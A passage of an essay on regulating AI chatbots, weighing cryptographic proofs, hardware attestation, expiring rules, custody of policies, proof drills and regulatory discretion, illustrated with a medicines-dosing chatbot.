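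Publishing what each proof does not show would make users less likely to read too much into it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes signed receipts for AI policy decisions, explains, for example, that a signature proves that a trusted key signed a statement, but not that the model or the policy code ran correctly. Its prototype also omits a dummy zero-knowledge circuit from the version of record. Such a circuit could have made the system look more rigorous without proving anything about the model.

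Small companies often cannot attest to the most important part of their product. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* reported that the main Google and Amazon services that give companies access to AI models did not offer hardware attestation of the models' answers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document such a feature. Users should know that a chatbot company renting its model from one of these providers could attest to its own filter but not to the model that writes the advice.

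A statement of limits takes little effort to write but could easily become fine print that nobody reads. It would be more useful if it appeared beside the proof and included a number, such as "This proof shows that our filter ran. In tests, the filter caught 54 percent of dangerous answers."

The statement should also explain what a missing proof means. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed formal verifier can certify every behaviour that complies with a policy, once the behaviours are complex enough. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. A regulator can still check that a filter ran, and the result does not show how often real systems would reach the limit. But a regulator that treated every uncertified action as a violation could punish some companies that had complied, so companies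 need a way to appeal.

Rules can also outlive their usefulness. Wijen cites a warning from earlier research on environmental governance that fixed rules rely too heavily on what people know when they write them. A rule could instead expire after a few years unless the regulator can show that it reduces incidents. This would have forced an early decision about truckers' electronic logs. Years later, the US Department of Transportation still could not determine their effect on crashes.

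The difficulty is that a good rule might expire because its benefit is hard to detect. Suppose a filter halves the rate of dangerous answers, from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level of statistical significance, the regulator would need to grade about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0002 + 0.0001)/0.0001² ≈ 235,000

answers with the filter and the same number without it. If the testers asked only difficult questions, for which the rates were 2 in 100 and 1 in 100, they would need about 2,300 of each. The regulator would then know that the filter works on difficult questions, which is probably enough to renew the rule.

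An expiry date also gives a company that dislikes the rule a reason to record incidents poorly, so someone else should supply the data. Rules against catastrophes should not expire in this way, because a lack of incidents could mean either that the rule is working or that nobody has tried to cause one.

### Custody of the rule and drills on single cases

An outside body could hold the approved version of the rule behind a company's proofs, along with its fingerprint, so that the company can't quietly weaken it. In Duddu and colleagues' KNOX sandbox, the hardware signs the policy together with the user's request, the permitted operations and the applicable regulations, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy unnoticed. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) proposes separate components for supplying the evidence, checking it against the policy,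 and allowing the action only after approval.

Custody slows changes, which could leave a dangerous flaw in place. The regulator could let the company add phrases to the blocklist immediately and review them afterwards, but require approval before it removes any. Most changes are harder to classify. A new filter might catch more overdoses but also block a pharmacist's correct warning about them. The custodian therefore needs staff who can judge a change, and it could become as slow or as friendly to the industry as any other regulator. Custody also doesn't fix a rule that was poor from the start.

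A different failure occurs when a company keeps millions of genuine records but cannot explain a single decision. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes an exercise to find out. An examiner picks one recent case, and the company has a limited time, perhaps 72 hours, to assemble a file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. The file needs four kinds of record:

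| Record | What it would contain for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| What happened | The parent's question, the answer, the filter's result and any human edits, with times |
| The system in force | The versions of the model and filter, their instructions and settings, and who approved recent changes |
| What the answer relied on | The source of the dosing information |
| Responsibility and learning | The person in charge of review, the checks made, and any changes afterwards |

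Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of weak controls, not as proof of wrongdoing. The company would have to fix the problem and repeat the drill. A few drills can reveal a common weakness. If the company could not reconstruct 5 percent of its cases, 20 drills on randomly chosen cases would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the risk to patients' privacy. The company could reduce the privacy risk by removing names and controlling who sees the file.

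The essay reports no trial of the idea, and a company could pass the drill by accurately reconstructing a terrible decision. The drill's greatest value may therefore be that someone has to read the case. A pharmacist following the file might notice that the chatbot never asked how much the child weighed. No proof would have revealed that omission if no rule required the question.

### Does discretion bring back empty promises?

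Several of these measures rely on broad duties or on officials' judgement. Cryptographic proof was attractive because it removed the need to trust either. A company can say that it takes reasonable care whether or not it does, and a regulator can ignore a friendly company or punish an unpopular one. New York's agency had wide discretion but missed nearly all the problems that the state's auditors later found in the same documents.

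Removing discretion has a drawback too, as a second experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator showed. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the experiment doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and required the regulator to choose the extra visits at random. The usual measures of process improved. The working-paper version reports that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for a violation. But the regulator found no more extreme polluters than before, and compliance rose only slightly.

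When inspectors could choose which plants to visit, they concentrated on the ones they suspected most. They visited half of the plants less than once a year but sometimes visited the dirtiest ones ten times. Using a model, the researchers estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. Assigning auditors at random worked because it removed a conflict of interest, but choosing plants to inspect at random meant ignoring what the inspectors knew about them.

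The regulator's knowledge was still poor, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce pollution further. Discretion and reliable evidence are therefore useful together. The result also depends on officials wanting to find the worst offenders, because a regulator that wanted to protect them could use its discretion to avoid inspecting them.

Relying only on what a company can prove may also encourage companies to show compliance without reducing risk, which proof was supposed to prevent. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents a model in which companies settle for visible signals of responsibility when enforcement depends on verifiable evidence and the signals cost less than real reductions in risk. Cheaper proofs could make that choice more attractive. The paper cites AI companies' partial compliance with earlier voluntary commitments to the White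 House as an example, which is consistent with the model but does not test it.

Regulators cannot prove that a judgement is correct, but they can make it easier to check. They can publish their reasons and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. They can also adapt Gujarat's repeat visits by having a second pharmacist grade a random tenth of the answers without seeing the first one's marks. If the two often disagree, the regulator knows that its figures are unreliable, which it could not learn from a company's promise to be careful.

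These procedures could themselves become rituals. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* proposes that regulatory pressure leads companies to add committees, roles and reports faster than they increase their control over AI systems. Nobody has established how often this happens, but the possibility is a reason to start with only a few of these procedures. Independent auditors and unannounced tests are the best supported by evidence, and proof drills take few resources to try.

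### Proof for facts, judgement for adequacy

A regulator could use proof to settle what happened and people to decide whether it was good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise recommends pairing standard evidence with professional judgement, so that audits do not turn into box-ticking. For the medicines chatbot, the work might divide like this:

| Question | Evidence or decision needed |
|---|---|
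| Did the approved filter check this answer? | Hardware attestation |
| Has anyone changed the record since? | A signed log, with copies of its fingerprints held outside the company |
| Is the company's record of its answers complete? | Comparison with conversations that users choose to share |
| Does the filter catch enough dangerous answers? | Pharmacists' grading of unannounced tests, and poison centre records |
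| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | A published decision by the regulator, with reasons |

Judgement can also lead to new rules that are worth proving compliance with. If a drill shows that the chatbot never asks for a child's weight, the regulator could require it to ask and to calculate the dose with approved code. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a system that could enforce this and gives a dosage calculation as an example. The agent runs code that auditors have examined and submits a proof that the code ran correctly. The system then checks the result and other verified facts against a written policy. The same facts always lead to the same decision, so an outsider can repeat the check later.

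The new rule would have a specification gap too. Suppose the safe dose of a medicine is 15 milligrams per kilogram, and the parent of a 10-kilogram child enters the weight in pounds, as 22. The approved code would calculate a dose of 330 milligrams instead of 150, and the proof would still be valid. A pharmacist who tested the chatbot with the kinds of mistakes parents make could find the error before a child received the wrong dose.
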